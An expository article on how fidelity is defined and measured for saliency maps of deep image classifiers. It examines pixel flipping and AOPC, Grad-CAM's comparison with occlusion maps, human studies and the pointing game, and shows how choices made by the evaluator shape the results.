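# How fidelity is defined for saliency explanations of deep networks, and how far the definitions are subjective

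## Saliency maps, fidelity and the missing ground truth

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, marks the parts of an input that mattered to a neural network's output. Many saliency maps explain image classifiers, which give an image a score for each class on a fixed list. Fidelity is how accurately a map identifies the parts that mattered. It is important whenever someone acts on the map. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on the lesion or on something irrelevant in the scan, and a developer who uses an inaccurate map to find the cause of a wrong answer will look in the wrong place. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure fidelity but have not agreed on one.

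Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined a typical image classifier. It learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives each class a probability. If such a network gives a photograph of a locomotive a probability of 0.9 for the class "locomotive", that probability can serve as the score, the value the model gives to the class being explained. Some researchers instead use the logit, which is the value before the final normalisation that makes the probabilities add up to one. The two can behave differently, since a probability can fall merely because another class's logit has risen. Either way, the class stays fixed, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies. If someone alters the photograph and the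 network now gives "bus" the highest probability, the score is still the one for "locomotive".

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write the score as f(x), where x is the image. A heatmap gives each pixel p a value h(p) that depends on x and f. For the locomotive photograph, the heatmap has 50,176 values, usually shown as colours over the picture.

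### How methods produce a map

One family of methods uses gradients. The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a simple version that plots the size of the derivative of the "cat" score at each pixel, so the bright pixels are those to which the score is most sensitive. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and a common choice is to keep the largest in absolute value.

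Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but without gradients. It splits the score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). It then repeats the split layer by layer down to the pixels. In its exact form, each split preserves the total, so the values h(p) add up to f(x).

Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

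These procedures compute different quantities. Samek and colleagues point out that derivatives show which change would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image is evidence for a car. For example, suppose a model scores two pixels as 2a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, so that the score is 1.2. A gradient map correctly ranks a first, because the derivatives are 2 and 1, and a relevance map correctly ranks b first, because the contributions are 0.2 and 1.

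### Fidelity, plausibility and accuracy

For saliency maps, fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with an input. Shanklin and colleagues define "faithfulness" in nearly the same way and treat "fidelity" as a synonym. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found that many recent works also treat the two terms as synonyms, but they would reserve "fidelity" for the measures and "faithfulness" for the property being measured. The vocabulary is generally loose. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions of explanation properties and warn that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

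Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse it with faithfulness, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information would correctly show what the classifier uses, even though it would overlap badly with a radiologist's outline of the tumour.

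An explanation can be useful without having fidelity to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Accuracy, finally, is a property of the model and measures how often it gets the class right. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives the example of a classifier that has perfect accuracy on polar bears but might still be detecting snow. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a real case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), when they compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses with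 excellent test accuracy. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly changed the neural network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

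An older meaning of "fidelity" is still used alongside this one: how closely the outputs of a simple model, such as a small decision tree, match those of a complex model on the same inputs. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, review work of this kind, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher". The local surrogate in the method LIME is similar, but it copies the model only around one input. Matching outputs do not show that the student computes them in the same way as the teacher, and Yang and colleagues note that it usually does not. But imitation is convenient to evaluate, because the teacher's outputs serve as the right answers. A saliency map makes no predictions, so it cannot be evaluated this way without an added rule for turning it into a prediction.

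### The locomotive on its tracks

Suppose the map for the locomotive photograph highlights the rails but not the engine. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network recognises locomotives by the rails. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) use this case to introduce the difficulty in *Restricting the Flow*.

The second possibility is plausible. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC competition recognised trains by rails and boats by water. So a viewer learns little about a map's fidelity from finding it odd, or from finding a good reason for the oddity. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) shows a map for the class "train" that includes the tracks, and says the network obviously learned to use them because most training images of trains also show tracks. This is a reasonable guess, but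 it is based on the training photographs, and a defective method could have produced the same map.

A numerical score does not remove the ambiguity if it depends on the object's location. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly maps for a brain-tumour classifier concentrate on the tumour, on a scale where 1 is chance. Their method's median was 4.20 for meningiomas and only 1.73 for gliomas, although the tumours were of similar size. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, and the classifier may well use signs outside the outlined region. If so, a faithful map would score low because it highlights those signs. The score of 1.73 therefore can't show whether the map is poor or the classifier uses the surrounding tissue.

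### Why no one can look up the answer

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with labels. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, similarly describe the error of a saliency map as its distance from the true map, but no one has the true map for an ordinary trained network. The field calls this problem missing ground truth.

Annotators cannot supply the missing ground truth. They can draw a box around a locomotive, but the box only shows where the locomotive is, and the evidence the network relies on is internal to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

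A researcher with the network's weights can compute the score of any image exactly, but the computation passes through many nonlinear layers in which pixels act jointly, and no single number in it is the importance of pixel 30,000. Cutting out the source tag gives evidence about the tag's importance, and together with the Ferrari example it makes a strong case that the tag mattered. However, this experiment settles only one hypothesis about one region and does not supply the other values needed to check a whole map.

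Each paper therefore substitutes a test for the comparison. The test looks for something that should be observable if the map is right, such as a fall in the score when the marked pixels are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg found such tests to be ad hoc, often unique to a paper and inconsistent with one another. Six years later, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives much the same diagnosis: most work defines faithfulness informally or through specific tests. The inference from a correct map to the expected result is usually a heuristic, a rule that seems reasonable but that no one has proved to measure fidelity. Hedström and colleagues add that without ground truth, no one can validate the test either. One can check whether a test gives consistent results under constant conditions, but not whether it measures what it should.

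### Two ways for a verdict to be subjective

The simplest way to assess a saliency map is for a person to judge it. Samek and colleagues compare three heatmaps of a handwritten 3: random dots, the whole digit filled in evenly, and a relevance map that stresses the middle bar and the gap on the left. They prefer the relevance map because those features separate a 3 from an 8, and remark that it "reflects human intuition very well". Their judgment sounds right, but it concerns how people tell digits apart, not how the network does. They wanted an automatic, objective measure for this reason.

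A verdict can also be subjective when no person looks at a map, if it depends on a choice by the evaluator that isn't settled by the model or by what the map is claimed to show. The common use of "objective" and "subjective" hides this. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) call criteria objective if the outcome comes from a machine and subjective if it comes from a human, so any score computed by a program counts as objective. But they also found no generally accepted criteria or thresholds for comparing methods, and concluded that individual researchers decide which criterion to use and when a result is good enough.

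In the two-pixel model, the evaluator makes such a choice when testing a map by removal, because some value has to replace the removed pixel. If that value is 0, removing a lowers the score by 0.2 and removing b lowers it by 1. If it is 0.5, removing b lowers the score by 0.5, but removing a raises it by 0.8, so pixel a changes from weak support to evidence against. The formula 2a + b doesn't determine which value should stand in for an absent pixel. The test is reproducible, but it is still subjective in this sense because its result depends on the value the evaluator chooses.

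In a real network, the replacement itself can also disturb the network. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a grey patch placed outside the box around the object changed the probability of the class by 0.09 on average over 1,000 photographs. A realistic fill in the same places changed it by 0.04, so more than half of the grey patch's effect there may come from its greyness. Nielsen and colleagues report that evaluators most often use black or the image mean, values the model never learned to handle in such places. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists other settings that matter: the size of the removed pieces, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one.

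The choice of faithfulness measure can reverse a result. When Hedström and colleagues compared three saliency methods on one small digit classifier, the plain gradient method came first or last depending on the measure.

However, the way a map was made sometimes limits the choice of test. An occlusion map made with a grey square records how far the score falls when the square covers part of the image, so a test with the same square checks what the map records. A gradient map measures only the effect of very small changes, so an evaluator who scores it by removal has to assume that it also predicts the effect of removal. This is why Shanklin and colleagues deny that choosing a measure is a neutral measurement decision.

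## Samek and colleagues measure how fast the score falls

Samek and colleagues wrote that people could judge heatmaps subjectively, but "an objective quality measure is missing". As far as they knew, no one had raised the problem before. They also wanted a measure for cases where nobody looks at the heatmap, such as when a program uses it to choose which regions to process with a computationally demanding algorithm. Their method, which appeared in 2015 and in a journal version in 2017, destroys the regions marked as relevant one after another and measures how fast the classifier's score falls.

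### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

The idea came from a slightly earlier paper by largely the same group. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the saliency method layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and needed a way to check its maps. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white. They coded white as -1 and black as 1, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying its value by -1.

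For each of 1,011 threes and 983 fours, they computed a relevance map, flipped the pixels in order from highest relevance to lowest, and recorded the network's prediction for the correct digit. The prediction fell sharply, but it fell very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The same contrast appeared in the average over all ten digits.

In one version, Bach and colleagues flipped only pixels outside the pen stroke. The prediction score again fell fast, and the network began to classify threes as eights, because the map gave high values to the blank area on the left where an eight has ink. They took this as a reason not to grade a map by its overlap with an outline of the object, since the network had used the blank area as evidence.

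They called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and pixel flipping a "starting point", and admitted that using digits has "a mild bias towards our method". A network learns digits well, and what it learns may resemble human reading more than it would for complex scenes. They also recognised that photographs would be harder, because a black-or-white pixel has only one other value while a coloured pixel has millions. They noted that a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

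Even on digits, a flip both removes and adds information. Turning a blank pixel black adds ink, so flips that change a three into an eight add evidence for "eight" as well as removing evidence for "three". The fall in the prediction combines both effects.

### From a ranking to a number

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. It has four steps:

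1. Compute the heatmap for the class that the network predicts, divide the image into small squares and rank the squares by their heatmap values.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random colour, and record the new score for the same class.
3. Leave that square as it is, replace the next one, record the score again, and continue until L squares are gone.
4. Average the falls in the score over all steps and all images.

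They call this order "most relevant first". The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k replacements, then

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)) ⟩, with the sum running from k = 0 to L,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the images. The term for k = 0 is always zero.

Suppose the locomotive photograph has a score of 0.9, and replacing a map's three top-ranked squares one at a time lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The falls from the original score are 0 (before any replacement), 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the AOPC is their average, 1.7/4, or 0.425. A second map ranks the same three squares in the opposite order, and the score drops to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Its AOPC is 1.1/4, or 0.275. The same squares are replaced and the final score is the same in both cases, but the first map has the higher AOPC because the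 score falls sooner.

The formula uses only the ranking from a heatmap, so doubling every value in the heatmap doesn't change its AOPC. This means the test can't check whether the relevance values add up to f(x). The AOPC also depends on the starting score. Since Samek and colleagues assume a score that is never negative, an image that starts at 0.4 can contribute a fall of at most 0.4. The measure therefore suits comparisons between maps for the same network and images, but it has no threshold above which a map counts as good.

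### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared three saliency methods with each other and with a random order. The methods were layer-wise relevance propagation, the simple gradient method (which they call sensitivity analysis), and deconvolution. Deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus, sends the output for a class backwards through the network's filters and discards negative signals on the way.

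Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet that mostly shows objects, and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. One network, trained on ImageNet, classified the object photographs. Another, trained on about 2.4 million MIT Places images, classified both sets of scenes. Each square was 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. They replaced the first 100 squares, 15.7% of the image, with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

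Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and sensitivity last.

All three methods beat the random order by much more on ImageNet than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, while the background matters less for recognising objects. If so, a low AOPC need not mean a bad map. If a network can recognise a kitchen by the stove, the sink or the cupboards, its score will fall only a little when a sixth of the picture is removed, even if the map ranks the regions accurately.

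On SUN397, the sensitivity maps surprisingly did worse than a random order. On MIT Places, with the same network, they did clearly better than random, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to SUN397 images being unlike those the network was trained on, so that the derivatives describe small variations of f in a region where training had not shaped it properly. The other two methods rely less on such local behaviour and were less affected.

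This probably explains only part of the result. If the derivatives were meaningless, ranking squares by them should do about as well as a random order, not worse. To do worse, the sensitivity maps must have favoured squares whose loss did less harm than average. One possible reason is that a random order scatters the damage over the whole picture, while a map may concentrate it in a few places, though the paper doesn't test this. It is also possible that the maps showed the derivatives accurately, but the derivatives were a poor guide to what happens when a square turns into noise.

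### What the evaluators chose

The procedure runs without a human judge, but Samek and colleagues had to fix several settings first. They were open about most of them.

In the journal version, Samek and colleagues say they used 9 by 9 pixel squares because 100 steps then cover a significant part of the image and because the size roughly matches the filters in the networks. An appendix repeats the test with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. Relevance propagation ranked first at every size, which is good evidence that its first place did not depend on the size. The order of the other two methods did change, with deconvolution beating sensitivity for squares of 9 and 19 pixels but not for the smaller ones.

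Samek and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Deconvolution maps look like pictures of the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. A square of about that size removes a filter's whole response, while a much smaller one barely affects it. Whether deconvolution or sensitivity maps are better therefore depends on the size of square chosen. Nothing about the network or the maps determines that choice, so this part of the ranking is subjective.

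Samek and colleagues have a more principled reason for using random colours. They count a region as highly relevant if replacing its content "in arbitrary ways" lowers the score, and they did not want to tie the test to one specialised way of removing information. They also preferred uniform random values to a statistical model of likely image content, because the model's assumptions could bias the result. However, uniform noise is itself a rather special replacement. Eighty-one independent random colours nearly always look like coloured static rather than plain sky, a blur or another object, so ten repeats nearly always test the same kind of replacement.

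The journal version adds that drawing colours uniformly at random ensures that the classifier is tested on inputs "off the data manifold", meaning unlike its training images. This fits badly with the explanation for SUN397, where the researchers discount the derivatives because the network had not learned to handle such images. Their own test relies on the network's response to images with up to a hundred squares of random noise, which it had not learned to handle either.

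In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues from the same group applied the test to Fisher vector classifiers, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small patches. This time they drew the replacements from a statistical model of the patches in the training data, the kind of model-based replacement that the journal version warns against. Their relevance maps again beat random orderings. Both ways of choosing replacements are reasonable, but with each, the test measures the classifier's response to a different kind of change in the image.

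More recent papers show that the choice of replacement can affect which method scores better. *MambaLIFT* (2026) proposes a saliency method for a newer family of image classifiers and compares it with a rival, MambaLRP, on 1,000 images. The new method did better in both configurations when the mean colour replaced the pixels, but not in both when a blurred copy replaced them, even though the maps were unchanged. Evaluators have to choose new settings for other kinds of data. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapts the AOPC to networks that process EEG recordings of brain activity by treating a whole recording channel as a "region" and replacing it with a mean value.

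Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 100 squares from each image, to save computing time and because they cared mainly about the most relevant regions. Even so, two configurations took about 36 hours on their workstation. The other 84% of each image stayed intact, so the test doesn't measure how well a map ranks that part. Samek and colleagues also describe the procedure as greedy, meaning that it removes one square after another and never tries other combinations.

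Changing L, the number of removals, can change which of two maps gets the higher AOPC, even when the network and the maps stay the same. Suppose a network gives a locomotive a score of 0.7 if at least one of two headlamps is visible, and adds 0.3 if the rails are visible. One map ranks the two headlamps first and the rails last. Another ranks the rails first, then the headlamps. After one removal, the score has not fallen under the first map, because the other headlamp is still visible, but it has fallen by 0.3 under the second. With L = 1, the AOPC is 0 for the first map and 0.15 for the second. After two removals, the score has fallen by 0.7 under the first map and still by only 0.3 under the second. With L = 2, the AOPC is 0.23 for the first map and 0.2 for the second.

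### Small files as a sign of quality

Samek and colleagues also believed that a heatmap should have low complexity, meaning that it should be "as sparse and non-random as possible" and highlight only the relevant parts. They measured complexity by the size of each heatmap's image file, since a sparse, orderly picture compresses better than a noisy one. On SUN397, the average PNG file was 154 KB for relevance propagation, 166 KB for deconvolution and 183 KB for sensitivity. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two datasets, with JPEG files, and with a standard measure of image entropy.

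This agrees with the AOPC ranking but supports it only weakly, because computing the file size doesn't involve the network. A method that drew the same small dot on every photograph would produce tiny files. Similarly, the evenly filled handwritten 3 that Samek and colleagues rejected should compress better than the shaded relevance map they preferred.

The preference for sparseness can also conflict with fidelity. If scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, an accurate map of a scene should be more spread out than a map of an object against an unimportant background. The relevance maps averaged 154 KB on both ImageNet and SUN397, and 155 KB on MIT Places. File size also reflects fine texture and other things, so these figures don't show that the maps were wrong, but they do suggest that file size is a poor test of whether maps are accurate. Samek and colleagues called complexity an auxiliary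 criterion, and it seems to be at most a preference about what a map should look like.

### Whether the test favours relevance propagation

Several of the researchers who proposed the test had also invented relevance propagation, the method that scored best on it. In response to the suspicion of bias, they argue that the test's assumption that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification is independent of relevance propagation's rule that the total is preserved. They also thought their set-up slightly disadvantaged the method. They had designed it for classifiers with two possible answers, where a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, but applied it to networks that other researchers had trained to distinguish many classes. They kept the parameters from the earlier paper without tuning them.

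The first argument is right that no method gains from having values that add up correctly, since the AOPC depends only on the ranking. But a test can suit a method in other ways. In a model that multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and adds up the results, replacing a pixel with random colours of mean m lowers the score on average by w(x − m). Relevance propagation gives the pixel the value wx, which exactly equals this average drop if the pixel values are centred so that m is zero. A sensitivity map gives the pixel only the size of w, whether the pixel is bright, dark or already at the mean.

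Some of this resemblance carries over to deep networks, although they are not linear. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that, in a common type of network without bias terms, the simplest rule for relevance propagation amounts to multiplying each pixel by its derivative. The 2015 comparison included neither that product as a separate method nor occlusion, which should do well on this kind of test.

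But the resemblance can't fully explain why relevance propagation won. Samek and colleagues tested versions of it with different values of a stabilising constant, which suppresses weak contributions. The version with a constant of 0.01, which stays closest to the simple rule, did much worse than the version with 100. In the appendix, a constant of 1 did better still. So the details of the method affected the result, but this also means that the size of its win depends on which version is used.

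The poor result for sensitivity analysis is harder to interpret. Samek and colleagues say the method "targets a slightly different problem". In one of their examples, a sensitivity map for the class "scooter" highlights an empty street. They accept this as valid for a gradient map, because drawing something like a motorbike on the street would raise the score. But covering the street with random noise may barely change the score, so the map could be entirely right about the derivatives and still get a low AOPC. On this evidence, relevance propagation is the better choice for someone who wants to know which parts of the picture support the answer, but the result doesn't show that sensitivity maps misrepresent the network.

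Deconvolution poses a different problem because, according to Samek and colleagues, no formula connects its values with the classifier's output. A low AOPC therefore cannot contradict any definite claim about the network unless the evaluator adds one, namely that the highest values mark the most relevant pixels.

### The classifier's own view

Samek and colleagues argue that a heatmap should reflect the classifier's "view", which need not match human intuition. In their experience, more accurate classifiers produce more intuitive heatmaps, but they see no guarantee that a heatmap will agree with a human's explanation.

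This is the main advantage of their test over visual inspection. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues say it makes perfect sense for rail tracks to be relevant to the class "train", and then use perturbation to seek objective support for their maps. An evaluator can do the same with the locomotive photograph. If the score falls sharply when static covers the rails, but hardly changes when static covers equally large areas elsewhere, that is evidence for the map whether or not anyone finds it sensible.

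Samek and colleagues still appeal to human judgement. They report that their numbers are "in line with the subjective impressions", since the sensitivity and deconvolution maps also look noisier. Without ground truth, they had few other ways to check the test. But if a map can be right and still look wrong, agreement between the scores and people's impressions is only weak evidence for the test.

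Samek and colleagues also use "quality" to mean more than fidelity. They write that heatmap quality depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the saliency method, and that a random classifier will yield uninformative maps. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10 images, the AOPC correlated with the network's performance during training, and they suggest using it to assess networks without labelled test images. This dependence on the classifier is useful for assessing networks but complicates using the AOPC to measure fidelity, because an accurate map of a bad classifier should count as faithful, and a low AOPC may be due to the classifier.

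Later authors nevertheless read the test as a measure of fidelity. Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, lists pixel flipping under "faithfulness" and treats a faster fall in the curve as a sign of a more faithful explanation. Szandała's test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified with a confidence of 1.00. Every image therefore had the same starting score, but the test left out images classified with lower confidence.

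Shanklin and colleagues defend this reading more carefully. They count the AOPC as a measure of faithfulness because it tests whether the map's ranking agrees with the model's behaviour "under the corresponding perturbations". In the 2015 experiment, the perturbations were up to 100 squares of random colour, each 9 pixels wide. An evaluator interested in other changes, such as a blurred headlamp or a missing track, needs a further argument that the same ranking would hold.

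## Selvaraju and colleagues use occlusion maps and human studies

Samek and colleagues tested a heatmap by replacing the regions it ranks highest. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared a heatmap with a second map made by covering one patch of the image at a time. They also showed maps to people and checked whether the maps located the right objects. They treat only the comparison with the second map as a test of faithfulness, but they rely heavily on the other results to argue for the method.

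### How Grad-CAM makes a map

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are meaningful (object parts, for example) but still have a position. In VGG-16, a common image classifier, these feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. The method has two steps:

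1. Compute the derivative of the class's logit y with respect to every cell (i, j) of every feature map Aₖ. The average over a feature map's Z cells is its weight: αₖ = 1/Z · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), where the sum runs over all feature maps and ReLU stands for replacing negative numbers with zero.

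The heatmap is coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it and multiply it by a finer map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

The averaging in the first step loses information. Suppose a feature map has four cells, and the derivative is 1 in one of them and 0 in the rest. The map's weight is then 0.25 in every cell, so the heatmap can highlight cells that have no effect on the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that the average is defensible when an object fills the frame but questionable for something like a small lesion.

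### Agreement with an occlusion map

Selvaraju and colleagues define the faithfulness of a visualization as its ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". They require this only in the neighbourhood of the given image. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) call this "local fidelity" in a shorter paper with the same main title.

To measure it, they needed a reference explanation, and "one obvious choice" was the occlusion map of Zeiler and Fergus. They recorded how much the score changed when they masked each patch, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the intensity of the saliency map in the same places. The averages over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 were:

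| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

CAM is Grad-CAM's predecessor. The c-MWP method passes a signal back through the network's positive connections and subtracts the part that the class shares with other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is "more faithful to the original model compared to all existing methods".

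Selvaraju and colleagues don't explain why occlusion is the obvious choice, but a good argument for it is that every value in an occlusion map is a measured change in the network's output, while a gradient map only predicts such changes. Zeiler and Fergus had already used occlusion to check another kind of visualization. They covered the part of an image that supposedly excited a feature map, saw the feature map's activity fall, and took this as validation. Occlusion is slow because the network has to run again for every patch position, so a fast method that gives similar results is useful.

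However, agreement with occlusion maps is a much narrower property than explaining the learned function. An occlusion map would score a perfect 1 against itself, so the test can't reveal any fault in the occlusion maps it uses as a reference.

The reference also depends on the size of the patch and, as in any removal test, on what fills it. For the cat picture that illustrates their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, the smallest covers 0.2% of the picture and the largest 16%. They preferred 35 by 35 as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance", which is a judgement about looks. They don't give a size for the correlation test. A large patch blurs the reference, which probably favours a coarse method like Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation. But resolution can't fully explain the correlations,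 because Guided Grad-CAM is also fine-grained and had the highest one.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, consider fidelity generally difficult to quantify and use two definitions. A map should mark either the smallest region whose alteration changes the prediction or the smallest region that is enough to preserve it. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough to preserve the prediction "dog", but changing it requires altering both. Covering only one dog, like covering one of the locomotive's two headlamps, may hardly lower the score. The occlusion map could then be nearly blank and agree poorly with a saliency map that correctly marks both dogs.

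Lim and colleagues combine their two definitions into one number with a harmonic mean. On images altered slightly to mislead the network, their own method scored 0.94 and Grad-CAM scored 0.14. Their method searches for a map that does well on both definitions, so its high score is partly to be expected.

### What a correlation of 0.26 supports

A rank correlation of 0.26 is weak. The ranks in one map account for roughly 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in the ranks in the other. This doesn't prove that Grad-CAM's maps are wrong, because the occlusion maps used as the reference may be noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report how well two occlusion maps with different patch sizes or fills agree with each other. If their correlation were only 0.4, then 0.26 would be quite good.

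Their numbers therefore support a modest claim: on these images, Grad-CAM orders the patches somewhat more as occlusion does than its rivals do.

Even this is unclear for CAM. CAM works only on networks that average their last feature maps and pass the averages straight to the final layer, so using it on VGG-16 requires replacing layers and retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that on such a network Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's, up to a constant, so the two maps differ only in the ReLU step. The gap between 0.254 and 0.208 must come from that step or from the change of network, not from a better way of weighting feature maps.

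### What people saw in the maps

For their first human study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose images from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contain exactly two categories of object, and made each map for one of the two categories. They asked 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which category each map depicted. The study used 90 pairs of image and category and four kinds of map, and each map received nine ratings. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation did not help the workers, and Guided Grad-CAM helped only moderately.

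The second study compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, and asked 54 workers to judge from the maps which network was more reliable. On a scale from -2 to 2, a score of 1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and 2 meant that it was clearly more reliable. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The shorter paper describes the Guided Grad-CAM score as meaning that VGG-16 is "clearly more reliable", although 1.27 is closer to "slightly".

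Selvaraju and colleagues present the first study as a test of class discrimination and the second as a test of trust, and they later cite both as evidence of interpretability. They are right not to count either as a test of faithfulness. Suppose a network recognises horses partly by their riders, and an accurate map for "horse" highlights the rider. A worker who sees the rider and answers "person" is marked wrong, which lowers the map's score even though the map is accurate.

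The second study gives some indirect evidence of fidelity, because the workers could not have told the networks apart if the maps didn't depend on the network. But the workers may have preferred the network whose maps fitted the object better, and a saliency method could produce neater maps for VGG-16 for reasons unrelated to that network's accuracy.

A case study in the same paper is more informative because the Grad-CAM maps led to a hypothesis that could have failed. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its test accuracy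 rose from 82% to 90%. However, more balanced training images might have helped even if the maps had been wrong.

### The pointing game and the location of objects

Selvaraju and colleagues require a good explanation to "localize the target category in the image", and they justify the ReLU step in Grad-CAM partly by its effect on localisation. Without it, the error in drawing boxes around objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the absolute values of the derivatives would have lowered the error to 58.19%, but they thought those maps looked "a bit worse" and noted that the benchmark doesn't fully test whether a map separates classes. So both localisation and appearance influenced the design of a method that they then presented as faithful.

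They also used the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The evaluator names a class present in the image and finds the highest point of the saliency map for that class. The point is a hit if it lies on, or within 15 pixels of, a human-annotated object of that class. The score is the proportion of hits, averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues designed the game to test how well maps locate objects in crowded scenes, not whether the maps are faithful to the network.

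A player who always points at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 without using the network, more than the 68.1% that layer-wise relevance propagation scored for one network.

Like other measures based on location, the game can penalise an accurate map. In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for "sink" highlights the tap. They say that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet" because taps and sinks often appear together. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map is correct. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) acknowledges that such misses may be the most insightful. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) raises the same objection but accepts the game as a reasonable proxy when the model is well trained. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) more sensibly lists the game as a measure of alignment with human annotations, separately from faithfulness.

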